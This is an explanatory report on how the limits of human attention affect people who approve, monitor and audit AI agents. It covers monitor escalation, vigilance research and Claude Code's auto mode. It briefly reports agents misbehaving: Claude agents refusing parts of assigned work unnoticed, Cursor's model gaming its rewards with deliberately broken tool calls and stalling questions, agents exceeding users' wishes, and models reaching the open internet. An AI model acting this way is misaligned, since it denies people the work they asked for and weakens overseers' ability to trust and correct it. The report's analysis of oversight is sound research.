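# Designing the job of reviewing AI agents around the limits of human attention

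## What reviewers of AI agents do and how attention fails

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or email. Companies that run agents also need human reviewers, who approve an agent's actions in advance, monitor it as it works or audit it later. Most of what reviewers see is harmless. Radar operators, airport baggage screeners and radiologists reading mammograms do similar work, since they also look for things that are rarely there. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s. In their experiments, people tend to miss a larger share of targets as a watch goes on and when targets are rare. Both tendencies matter when setting reviewers' hours, testing reviewers and judging their results.

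AI agents already produce far more work than people can read. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. AI models that serve as monitors therefore read the agents' transcripts first. A transcript is the record of an agent's actions, tool outputs and written reasoning. The monitors pass a small part of this material to people, a step called escalation.

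### Four review jobs

The most familiar job is approving an action before it runs. For example, an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test, and the agent stops to ask whether it may delete a folder. The screen shows the command and perhaps a line of explanation, and the engineer allows it or refuses. One such decision can take seconds. The number a person makes in a day is less certain, but Pistillo and colleagues provide indirect evidence by quoting an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions amount to "around 80% idly waiting for human input". As a rough illustration, an engineer who runs five agents, each with a question every ten minutes, faces 30 requests an hour and 240 in an eight-hour day. Every unanswered request delays work the engineer wants done, whereas the harm from a bad approval may not show for weeks. After many requests under these conditions, reviewers can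 develop approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading closely.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, proposes that each organisation cap this load at the number of reviews a person can sustain. The organisation would also track approvals per hour, time spent per request and how often reviewers overrule the agent. If requests exceeded the cap, the system would have to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. These are proposals, not measurements, and the share of requests that a careful reader would refuse also seems to be undocumented.

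Watching an agent live is different in that there are no separate items to count. The reviewer follows one run, or several side by side, for as long as they last, and has to decide at each moment whether to step in. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, met the difficulty with a model that it had trained for long tasks. During limited internal use its staff saw failures that the company's earlier tests had not captured. The company paused access. As OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts, it restored limited access only after it had added monitoring of whole runs and given users more visibility and control. A person can also be in charge of a run and notice nothing. In an Anthropic case from 2026 that Webull, a brokerage with a news page, reported, Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task and their human operators did not realise. A manual review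 turned it up three days later. (Presumably nobody was looking at a screen for most of those three days, which is rather the point: "live" oversight of a long run is often intermittent.)

There are better figures for how many flagged transcripts people read. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's disclosures that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that people read about 50. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), which discusses Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, a second stage of software filters out false positives and leaves some 50 transcripts for researchers in AI control, the field concerned with limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do. OpenAI has a similar system. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers of automated checks before a human response, from probes of a model's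 internal activity to an automated investigation. In March 2026 the news site AINews reported that an earlier version had sent people about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in five months, out of tens of millions of agent runs. Many of these came from the company's own test attacks, and there were no alerts of the highest severity.

That is a little under 50 a week, about the same as at Anthropic. At half an hour each, 50 transcripts take 25 hours, so one person could read them all in a quiet week. Half an hour is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one. Pistillo and colleagues write that a responder should either dismiss a false alarm quickly or pause the agent within 30 minutes, though some reviews take substantially longer. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reading three minutes later, and it took another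 two and a half hours to stop the run. But if an incident produced 5,000 flags, a team that reads 50 a week would need nearly two years to review them.

How often reviewers see a real problem depends on how transcripts are filtered, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose agents produce 100 million transcripts in a week, the top of the range that Anthropic's figures imply, and 1,000 of them contain a real problem. If the monitor flags 100,000 transcripts and catches 800 of the problems, 0.8% of the flagged transcripts contain a real problem, up from 0.001% of all transcripts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) reports that radiologists in North America find three or four cancers in every 1,000 women they screen. Further filtering should raise the share of problems again among the 50 transcripts that people read.

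A low rate of problems can still mean a large number of them. In *Scoop*, an Axios report from September, Mills (2026) wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. An incident under investigation is not a confirmed failure, and tens of thousands is a small number next to hundreds of millions of transcripts.

The remaining job is auditing finished work, which can be as small as reading the records of a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this when it evaluates agents, because the result of a task may not show how the agent reached it. The largest audits search everything a company has kept. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, about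 2% of the total. That was far too many for people to review, so the company relied on its own models and on tools that examine a model's internal workings. Even so, Anthropic did not find an incident from January until August.

In another Anthropic audit, people read about one conversation in two million. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 a safety classifier did not run on a channel that collected contractors' feedback. The channel held 133 million conversations. Anthropic later had a Claude model scan the logs, and people then checked 62 flagged conversations by hand. They found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. The conversations were mostly chats rather than agent work.

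An auditor can instead draw transcripts at random, which does not depend on the monitor's judgement but is unlikely to find rare problems. In the invented week above, the monitor missed 200 problems among 99.9 million unflagged transcripts, or about one in 500,000. Someone who reads 1,000 of those transcripts at random has a 0.2% chance of finding even one problem. But an audit is the only check on some traffic, because monitors do not cover everything. According to ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors samples 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and 0.02% of the rest.

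Companies test the software in this chain by writing synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the kind of harmful action a misaligned agent might take, and checking whether the monitors flag them. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this method. Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable test of the people at the end of the chain that anyone had run or made public. Our knowledge of how such people fail comes from psychology.

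### Why detection falls over a watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could keep a useful watch. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, studied the question in the laboratory and published the results in 1948. Each volunteer sat alone for two hours, watching a pointer on a blank clock face. The pointer moved one small step every second, and the volunteer pressed a key whenever it made a double step. There were 12 double steps among some 1,800 movements in every half hour, and none was hard to see for someone who was looking. Volunteers missed about 15% of them in the first half hour and about a quarter in the second, and they stayed near that level for the remaining hour.

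This is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect less the longer they watch without a break. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, call it one of the most robust findings in attention research, and they cite trained lifeguards whose detection of drowning swimmers dropped within ten minutes. The field evidence is less uniform on whether professionals decline in the same way over a working session. The clock's double step was over in an instant, and a volunteer who blinked at the wrong moment missed it. Wolfe points out that vigilance experiments typically use such fleeting signals, while a radiologist or baggage screener studies an image that stays on the screen until they move on.

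Psychologists disagree about why vigilance declines. One group treats attention as a limited resource. On this view, which goes back to Daniel Kahneman's work in 1973, watching is hard mental work even if it looks like idleness, and continuous watching uses up capacity faster than the watcher can restore it. More demanding tasks should therefore cause a steeper decline. In 1995, Judi See and colleagues pooled the results of many vigilance experiments and found roughly this pattern, with people losing more of their ability to tell signals from background when the task was harder. But the resource view does not easily explain the timing. Sharpe and Tyndall note that the decline often sets in very quickly and that a short break or a change of task can undo it just as quickly, which would be odd if the resource had run out.

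The rival explanation is boredom from too little to do. Ian Robertson and colleagues argued in 1997 that repetition makes responding automatic, so people keep responding while their minds wander. This fits what people report about zoning out, and it explains why a change of task helps. It also fits a 2007 experiment with simulated drones, in which Parsons and colleagues found that the decline disappeared once participants could act on the threats they detected instead of only reporting them. But Sharpe and Tyndall observe that detection also falls in complex, absorbing tasks that nobody could do automatically. They also describe a compromise that David Thomson and colleagues proposed in 2015, in which people keep their capacity for attention but gradually lose control over it, so more of it goes to stray thoughts. Sharpe and Tyndall think this still does not explain why lapses are inevitable.

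Both sides of the dispute would give a watcher breaks, but they disagree about what to do between them. If attention is a resource that runs down, an employer should make the work lighter, with clearer displays and fewer things to track. If the problem is boredom, lighter work makes it worse, and the watcher needs variety, decisions and something to act on. If software removes the easy transcripts and leaves a short queue of puzzling ones, the reviewer will tire sooner on the resource view but stay awake on the boredom view. Neither experiment above settles which effect is larger in a given job, and the answer quite possibly varies between jobs.

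### Telling two kinds of decline apart

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. It doesn't depend on how long someone has been working, so they can show it in the first minute even when well rested.

A reviewer can miss a problem because it did not stand out, or because it stood out somewhat but the reviewer wanted more evidence before flagging it. A count of misses alone cannot separate these two causes, but signal detection theory can. In this theory, every transcript arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Suspicion follows a bell curve with a low average for harmless transcripts and one with a higher average for real problems, and the simplest version of the theory gives both curves the same width. The reviewer flags every transcript that arouses suspicion above some cutoff. Because the curves overlap, any cutoff lets some problems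 through and flags some harmless transcripts.

Two rates are enough to recover the picture. The hit rate is the share of real problems that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer flags. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(10%) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves:

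d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The criterion, written c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the point midway between them:

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A c of zero means no leaning either way, and a higher c means that the reviewer needs more evidence before flagging. (The vocabulary can mislead. In medicine, as Wolfe warns, "sensitivity" usually means the hit rate itself.)

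Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of real problems and 10% of harmless transcripts, so d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12. Later, the hit rate falls to 65%. The table shows two ways this could have happened and the results for a batch of 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain a real problem.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Problems caught, of 20 | Harmless transcripts flagged, of 980 |
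|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 16 | 98 |
| More reluctant to flag | 65% | 4% | 2.14 | 0.68 | 13 | 39 |
| Less able to tell the difference | 65% | 10% | 1.67 | 0.45 | 13 | 98 |

The reluctant reviewer's sensitivity has hardly changed, but the cutoff has gone up, so fewer transcripts of either kind exceed it. In the other case, the two curves have moved closer together, so the reviewer catches fewer problems for the same number of false alarms. The value of c rises in this case too, because it is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which has shifted. The cutoff is still 1.28 standard deviations above the harmless average, so the rise doesn't mean the reviewer has become more cautious.

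An employer can reduce reluctance by changing what reviewers expect and fear. It can tell them that problems are more common than they seem, reduce the consequences of a false alarm for the person who raises it, or let reviewers meet real problems more often. If any of this works, the reviewer goes back to 80% and 10%, and the only drawback is the extra false alarms. Rest would do little, since the reviewer's ability to recognize problems is not impaired. Rare targets tend to make people more reluctant. Wolfe reports that misses rise and false alarms fall when targets become scarce, and regards the shift in criterion as an important part of the prevalence effect, though not all of it.

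A reviewer who has lost sensitivity needs something that makes problems stand out again, such as a break, a shorter session, a clearer display, better training or a second person. Urging the tired reviewer to flag more is a poor substitute. With d′ at 1.67, returning to 80% hits would double the false alarm rate to about 20%, and someone would have to deal with about 200 harmless flags per batch instead of 98.

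An employer who mistakes one decline for the other can therefore spend money on the wrong fix. The most convenient statistic, the share of flags that are real problems, is misleading here. At the start, 16 of the reviewer's 114 flags were real problems, or 14%. For the reluctant reviewer it is 13 of 52, or 25%, which looks like an improvement even though the reviewer now misses seven problems instead of four. Telling the two declines apart requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and measuring the hit rate requires a set of transcripts whose problems are already known. The set also has to be fairly large, because with only 20 known problems, hit rates of 80% and 65% differ by just three transcripts.

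## The case for redesigning the reviewer's job

One response to these weaknesses is to keep people in the job and change their hours, training and incentives. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the fullest case for this. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, and Samir Passi works at the research institute Data & Society. They argue that extended use of AI wears down the abilities people need to supervise it, and they want companies to give reviewers' needs the same weight as agents' capabilities.

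Advocates of redesigning the job would keep people in it because an agent works out its own steps, and advance testing can't cover everything it might do. Some errors are hard or impossible to reverse, so someone has to judge the agent's actions as they happen. Many deployed systems already depend on people for this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 such systems, in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

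### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised the same worry about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automated these because they thought human operators were unreliable, yet they left the operators every task they could not work out how to automate. The main one was taking over when something went wrong.

An operator who only watches gets no practice at controlling the process. In Bainbridge's example, an experienced operator who needs to change the output makes a few adjustments and it moves smoothly to its new level, while a beginner overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. After monitoring for a long time, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, and will probably have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, since people learn how a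 process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Early automated plants had staff who had once run them by hand, but later operators would not have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely intervene.

The job was also unpleasant because it was very boring and carried a lot of responsibility. At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Bainbridge suggested having operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator if that was impractical.

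Mitchell and colleagues take their diagnosis from this paper, but one of its conclusions supports them less. Citing Mackworth's research, Bainbridge held that nobody can watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, so automatic alarms must do the basic monitoring. The clock experiment doesn't justify a claim that strong, since Mackworth's volunteers kept catching most of the signals. But anyone who accepts the claim has a reason to take the watching away from people, whatever their working conditions.

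### How supervising agents could weaken the supervisor

In a single run, an agent can produce plans, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs faster than a person can read them. To judge one request properly, a reviewer must keep track of the agent's goal, what it has already done and what it is likely to do next. Users take shortcuts instead. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Some of the developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

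An experiment shows how this shortcut can let defects through. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the built-in checks did not catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. The sessions were short and involved little reading, so volume alone cannot explain the misses. People seem to stop checking when work looks finished.

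The evidence for the next step, the loss of skill, is thinner. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who used AI assistance for some colonoscopies but not others. They compared the unassisted procedures from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

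Experiments disagree on whether AI assistance helps people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those who learned it without AI. In another, access to an assistant raised people's unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. In both experiments, people who asked the AI for explanations tended to do better than those who had it do the work, but participants chose how to use it, so their way of using it may not explain the difference. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people who had used an assistant on fraction problems then did worse without it and gave up more readily. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that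 such results alone do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

These studies are also only indirect evidence for the claim, because the doctors and engineers were doing a task with help, whereas a reviewer judges work that an agent has done. An engineer who delegates coding all day and approves the results is in a similar position to them. A full-time reader of transcripts also gets no practice at coding but gets plenty at reading transcripts, and the studies don't show whether that makes up for the lack of coding practice. In the programming experiment, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These figures are rough, since there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but they suggest that a reviewer who loses the underlying skill will miss more.

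The last step concerns training, in which developers use people's reactions to improve their models. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and a developer counts each approval as a success, training will favour plans that are easy to approve without thought. The next reviewer then has even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not observed it.

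Part of the loop already exists. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding tool Cursor turns users' responses into rewards for its model, with a new version as often as every five hours. The model found ways to exploit the rewards. Cursor was discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Cursor's staff caught and corrected both problems, and they argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test. That is plausible for failures that users notice. But one of Cursor's measures of improvement is how often the agent's edits stay in the code, and an edit with an unnoticed defect stays there too. Neither exploit depended on a tired reviewer, so the role of reviewer fatigue in the loop is still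 a conjecture. A company could also break the loop by auditing approvals before training on them.

### What would change in the job

Mitchell and colleagues list measures for software and for the workplace. Those below concern the job itself.

| Measure | What it guards against | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced breaks | Loss of concentration in long sessions | Laboratory research on vigilance |
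| Rotation to other tasks, or to the same task without AI | Fatigue and a habit of deferring to the agent | Research on monitoring automated systems and drones |
| Shared shifts | Reliance on one tired person in a long or high-stakes run | US duty and rest rules for flight crews |
| Planted errors, with a break, rotation or retraining after a miss | A decline in judgement that nobody notices | Airport baggage screening |
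| Regular practice without AI | Loss of the expertise behind good review | Research on AI in the workplace |
| Separation of reviewers from those who gain by approval | A motive to let things through | Theory of effective oversight |
| Removal of output targets, with rewards for careful review | Pressure to hurry | Theory of effective oversight |

The theory in the last two rows comes from Sterz and colleagues. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as saying that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own state and the motivation to do the job properly. Breaks and shifts protect self-control, practice protects knowledge, and the last two measures protect motivation. None of the seven measures gives reviewers more power, but a companion report, *The Oversight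 Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), urges companies to assign oversight only to people with the authority, time, training and expertise to act.

All seven ideas draw on earlier research into other kinds of work, and Mitchell and colleagues cite no trial of them on people who review agents. They also propose two measures of their own. One tracks whether a reviewer asks for more information as the stakes rise. The other checks whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. They report no test of either, and they warn that managers could use such records for surveillance.

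Some of the measures conflict with the way people use agents. An engineer who approves their own agent's actions gains from a quick yes, so separating the roles means bringing in a second person and waiting for their answer. Shifts and rotation also require time for handovers. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. A reviewer who takes over halfway through a long run would need similar time, or would have to decide with little knowledge of what came before.

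Bainbridge also warned against keeping operators alert by deliberately making the computer fail more often. Operators would stop trusting it, and they might then do the work themselves as well as checking the machine. Planted errors carry some of this risk. A little extra distrust may be welcome in a reviewer of agents, though, and an employer can limit the damage by disclosing each planted error soon after the reviewer's decision.

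The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article from outside this group of authors, says institutions should require practice without AI, and compares it to pilots regularly flying without autopilot. Such practice would also show an employer how much skill people still have. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI help. For those who had asked for help, scores from the assisted period overestimated how well they did alone afterwards.

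*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a rare attempt to redesign oversight work in a real workplace. The study followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. The tutors had to review only five conversations a week and found the load manageable, but they called the work boring and did not know whether their feedback changed anything. The researchers then let them choose which conversations to review and share interesting ones with each other, and used their feedback once to revise the assistant's instructions. The tutors valued the new features but still doubted that their reviews mattered. The study did not measure how many errors they caught, but telling reviewers what came of their flags would be an easy addition to the list.

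Mitchell and colleagues give no session lengths, no rate for planting errors and no threshold for sending a reviewer to rest or retrain. These details matter. Suppose an employer plants ten errors and retrains anyone who misses four or more. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of errors would fail about 12% of the time, while one who had dropped to 65% would still pass about half the time.

### Objections and replies

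Some critics expect people to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They also cite users who report losing focus, but some of these reports are blog posts and an anonymous Reddit comment, which are weak evidence about whether the problem will last. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is better evidence, and it partly supports the critics. Frequent users of agents did no better than others, but participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their first results. Practice alone might explain the gain, because no group went without feedback. Participants also seemed to lose the alertness that followed a visible failure quickly.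 They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. People may well adapt if they keep finding out what they missed. They rarely find out in ordinary approval work, which is an argument for planting errors and promptly telling reviewers which ones they missed.

Others say that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools help, but reply that explanations can mislead and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) partly supports them. The paper's new display set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. This counts against relying on tools alone,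 but it doesn't show that breaks or rotation would do better. Finding errors faster also helps a team with more transcripts than it can read.

The remaining objection is that well-aligned models will need no watching. The paper replies that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. This is convincing for current agents, given the failures that OpenAI's staff saw only after its model for long tasks was in use. The paper also observes that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, and concludes that human feedback can no longer be counted on to correct the models. This undercuts its own case, because if human approvals matter less in training, so do the approvals of tired people, and the feedback loop weakens.

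Partial success at alignment may make agents harder to review. As Passi and Singh point out, a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent and its failures are harder to notice. Fewer failures would reduce overall harm, but would also give reviewers less practice at catching those that remain.

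## The case for relying less on reviewers' attention

Breaks, rotation and planted errors are worthwhile only if a rested and motivated reviewer can do the job well enough. Several researchers, and at least one AI company, doubt that anyone can. They think people can't pay enough attention to check what agents produce, whatever the working conditions, but they disagree about the remedy. Some would ask for human review less often and have software do the routine monitoring. Others consider a person in the loop the wrong safeguard, and would place the responsibility on the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them.

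### The limits of training and willpower

In *Designing for human attention*, psychologists Sharpe and Tyndall argue that perfect sustained attention is biologically impossible. They open with a 2013 train crash in New York that killed four passengers. The train had no fault and the driver was sober, but he went into a daze and did not slow down for a curve. They say that more training and appeals to effort, the usual responses from employers, cannot prevent every lapse, because even elite soldiers, experienced meditators and people with unusually good working memory still lapse, though they do better than average. They add that attention rises and falls several times a second, and that the brain systems behind intense focus cannot run without pause. They would therefore give continuous monitoring to technology and save people for work that needs context and judgement.

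The biology supports a weaker claim than this, because a dip in attention that lasts a fraction of a second matters little when a transcript stays on the screen. The article also cites an experiment that is evidence against it. Hopstaken and colleagues told tired participants that the time left on the task depended on how well they did, and their accuracy returned to its starting level. So at least part of the decline came from unwillingness, although an employer can hardly offer people an early finish every hour. Sharpe and Tyndall also praise the mandatory breaks of air traffic controllers, so they don't oppose better schedules.

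A later paper, *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* by Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), is more cautious. They call the existence of a hard ceiling an open empirical question and accept that experienced operators in some workplaces partly compensate for the decline. They also raise a problem with handing the watching to software. They consider watching automation for rare failures, the job Bainbridge described, perhaps the worst possible match for human attention. A reviewer who spends the day supervising the monitor instead of the agent has nearly the same job, with fewer failures to find. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, adds that one person can suffer from overload and boredom on the same day.

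### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which software approves or denies these requests, the default for most subscribers. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode handles approvals. Reading a file or editing code inside the project needs no approval. Riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could sway it. A quick first pass tends to block, and a slower second pass reasons about whatever the first one flagged. After a block, the agent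 usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over the decisions.

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that users were approving nearly everything. The first account gave an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. A high approval rate alone does little to show that users were inattentive, because even a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97% of requests if fewer than 3% deserved refusal. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before it started work, so they were willing to say no. But a plan is easier to read than a command and gives users more to dislike.

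Many users had also given up reviewing. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point switched approval requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. For many users, then, the realistic alternative to auto mode is to run the agent without any checks.

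Anthropic also measured how well people review. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they understood the work to be a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also counted the cases where the testers and auto mode disagreed, so the full comparison can be worked out.

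| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A system that stopped every command that either the tester or auto mode flagged would have caught 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. Testers caught 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, which is lower than their overall rate. A person who reviewed only the doubtful cases might do better, but the study did not test that.

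The testers also got worse over a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, but other explanations are possible. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random, and people who click quickly reach their 50th request sooner than careful people do. It also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell whether they had become worse at distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones or more willing to approve any command.

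The comparison also favors the software in other ways. The testers worked on someone else's code in an environment set up for the study, and a bad approval would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead. It also compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. These limitations don't eliminate the 75-point gap in the experiment, but they are a reason not to treat 13.6% as the hit rate of an engineer protecting a production database.

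The classifier also makes mistakes. In the earlier tests, Anthropic ran it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let about nine (17%) through. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite its history. Only the user knows what they meant, so clarifying it is a good use of their limited attention. Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

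### Turan's model of a reviewer who tires

If reviewers get worse with every request, each harmless request has a cost, because it uses up attention that a dangerous one may need later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this into a simulation. A guard, meaning software that screens an agent's actions, gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. It allows actions below some threshold and escalates the rest to one reviewer. The reviewer's reliability r is the chance of stopping a dangerous action, and it depends on load, the number of reviews so far:

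r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

A reviewer with capacity C = 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review. Reliability is 0.5 at the 50th review and 0.2 from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 coding actions, chosen to be difficult. An intermediate threshold worked best. A low threshold sends the reviewer so many actions that they tire and let dangerous ones through, while a high threshold lets the guard approve dangerous actions without review.

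| Reviewer's capacity C | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve behind these results and acknowledges not fitting it to any measurements of people. The curve makes simulated reviewers do worse under a heavy load, so the simulation is not evidence that real reviewers do. It shows how large the effect would be if real reviewers tired in the same way.

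The best escalation rate doesn't apply to ordinary work either. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions (66%) as dangerous, and the best policy with C = 25 escalates 64%. A guard that ranked the actions perfectly would escalate exactly the dangerous ones. Among real requests, where perhaps one in a hundred is dangerous, the best rate could be far lower. It would depend on how well the guard ranked them, and Turan's guard was weak. To catch every dangerous action, it had to escalate nearly all the harmless ones too.

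The labels are also uncertain. They are Turan's own judgements, and as a check, three AI personas labelled the same actions after being prompted to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. The personas' agreement was 0.52 on the kappa statistic, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. No people took part in the check, so the kappa figure shows how much a model's labels change with its instructions. Human reviewers might agree with each other more or less than the personas did.

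In Turan's formula, load only goes up, because the reviewer never takes a break or hands over to someone else. Under the same formula with C = 25, five reviewers who handled 25 actions each would catch every dangerous one, even if the guard escalated everything. So the formula supports shifts and rotation as much as asking less often, unless breaks fail to restore attention. The formula also treats extra escalations as harmful only when they come before a dangerous action. An auditor who reads finished transcripts can start with the highest risk scores, so harmless transcripts added to the end of the queue only take more time, but someone approving live requests has to review them in the order they arrive.

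Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect also matters. Turan calls it optimistic, and in Anthropic's experiment, testers early in their sessions caught 17% of dangerous actions. If a fresh reviewer started at that rate and then tired along Turan's curve, the best policy with C = 25 would let about 90% of dangerous actions through, and full escalation would let through about 93%. The threshold would hardly matter, but it would matter whether the software could block actions by itself, as auto mode can and Turan's guard cannot.

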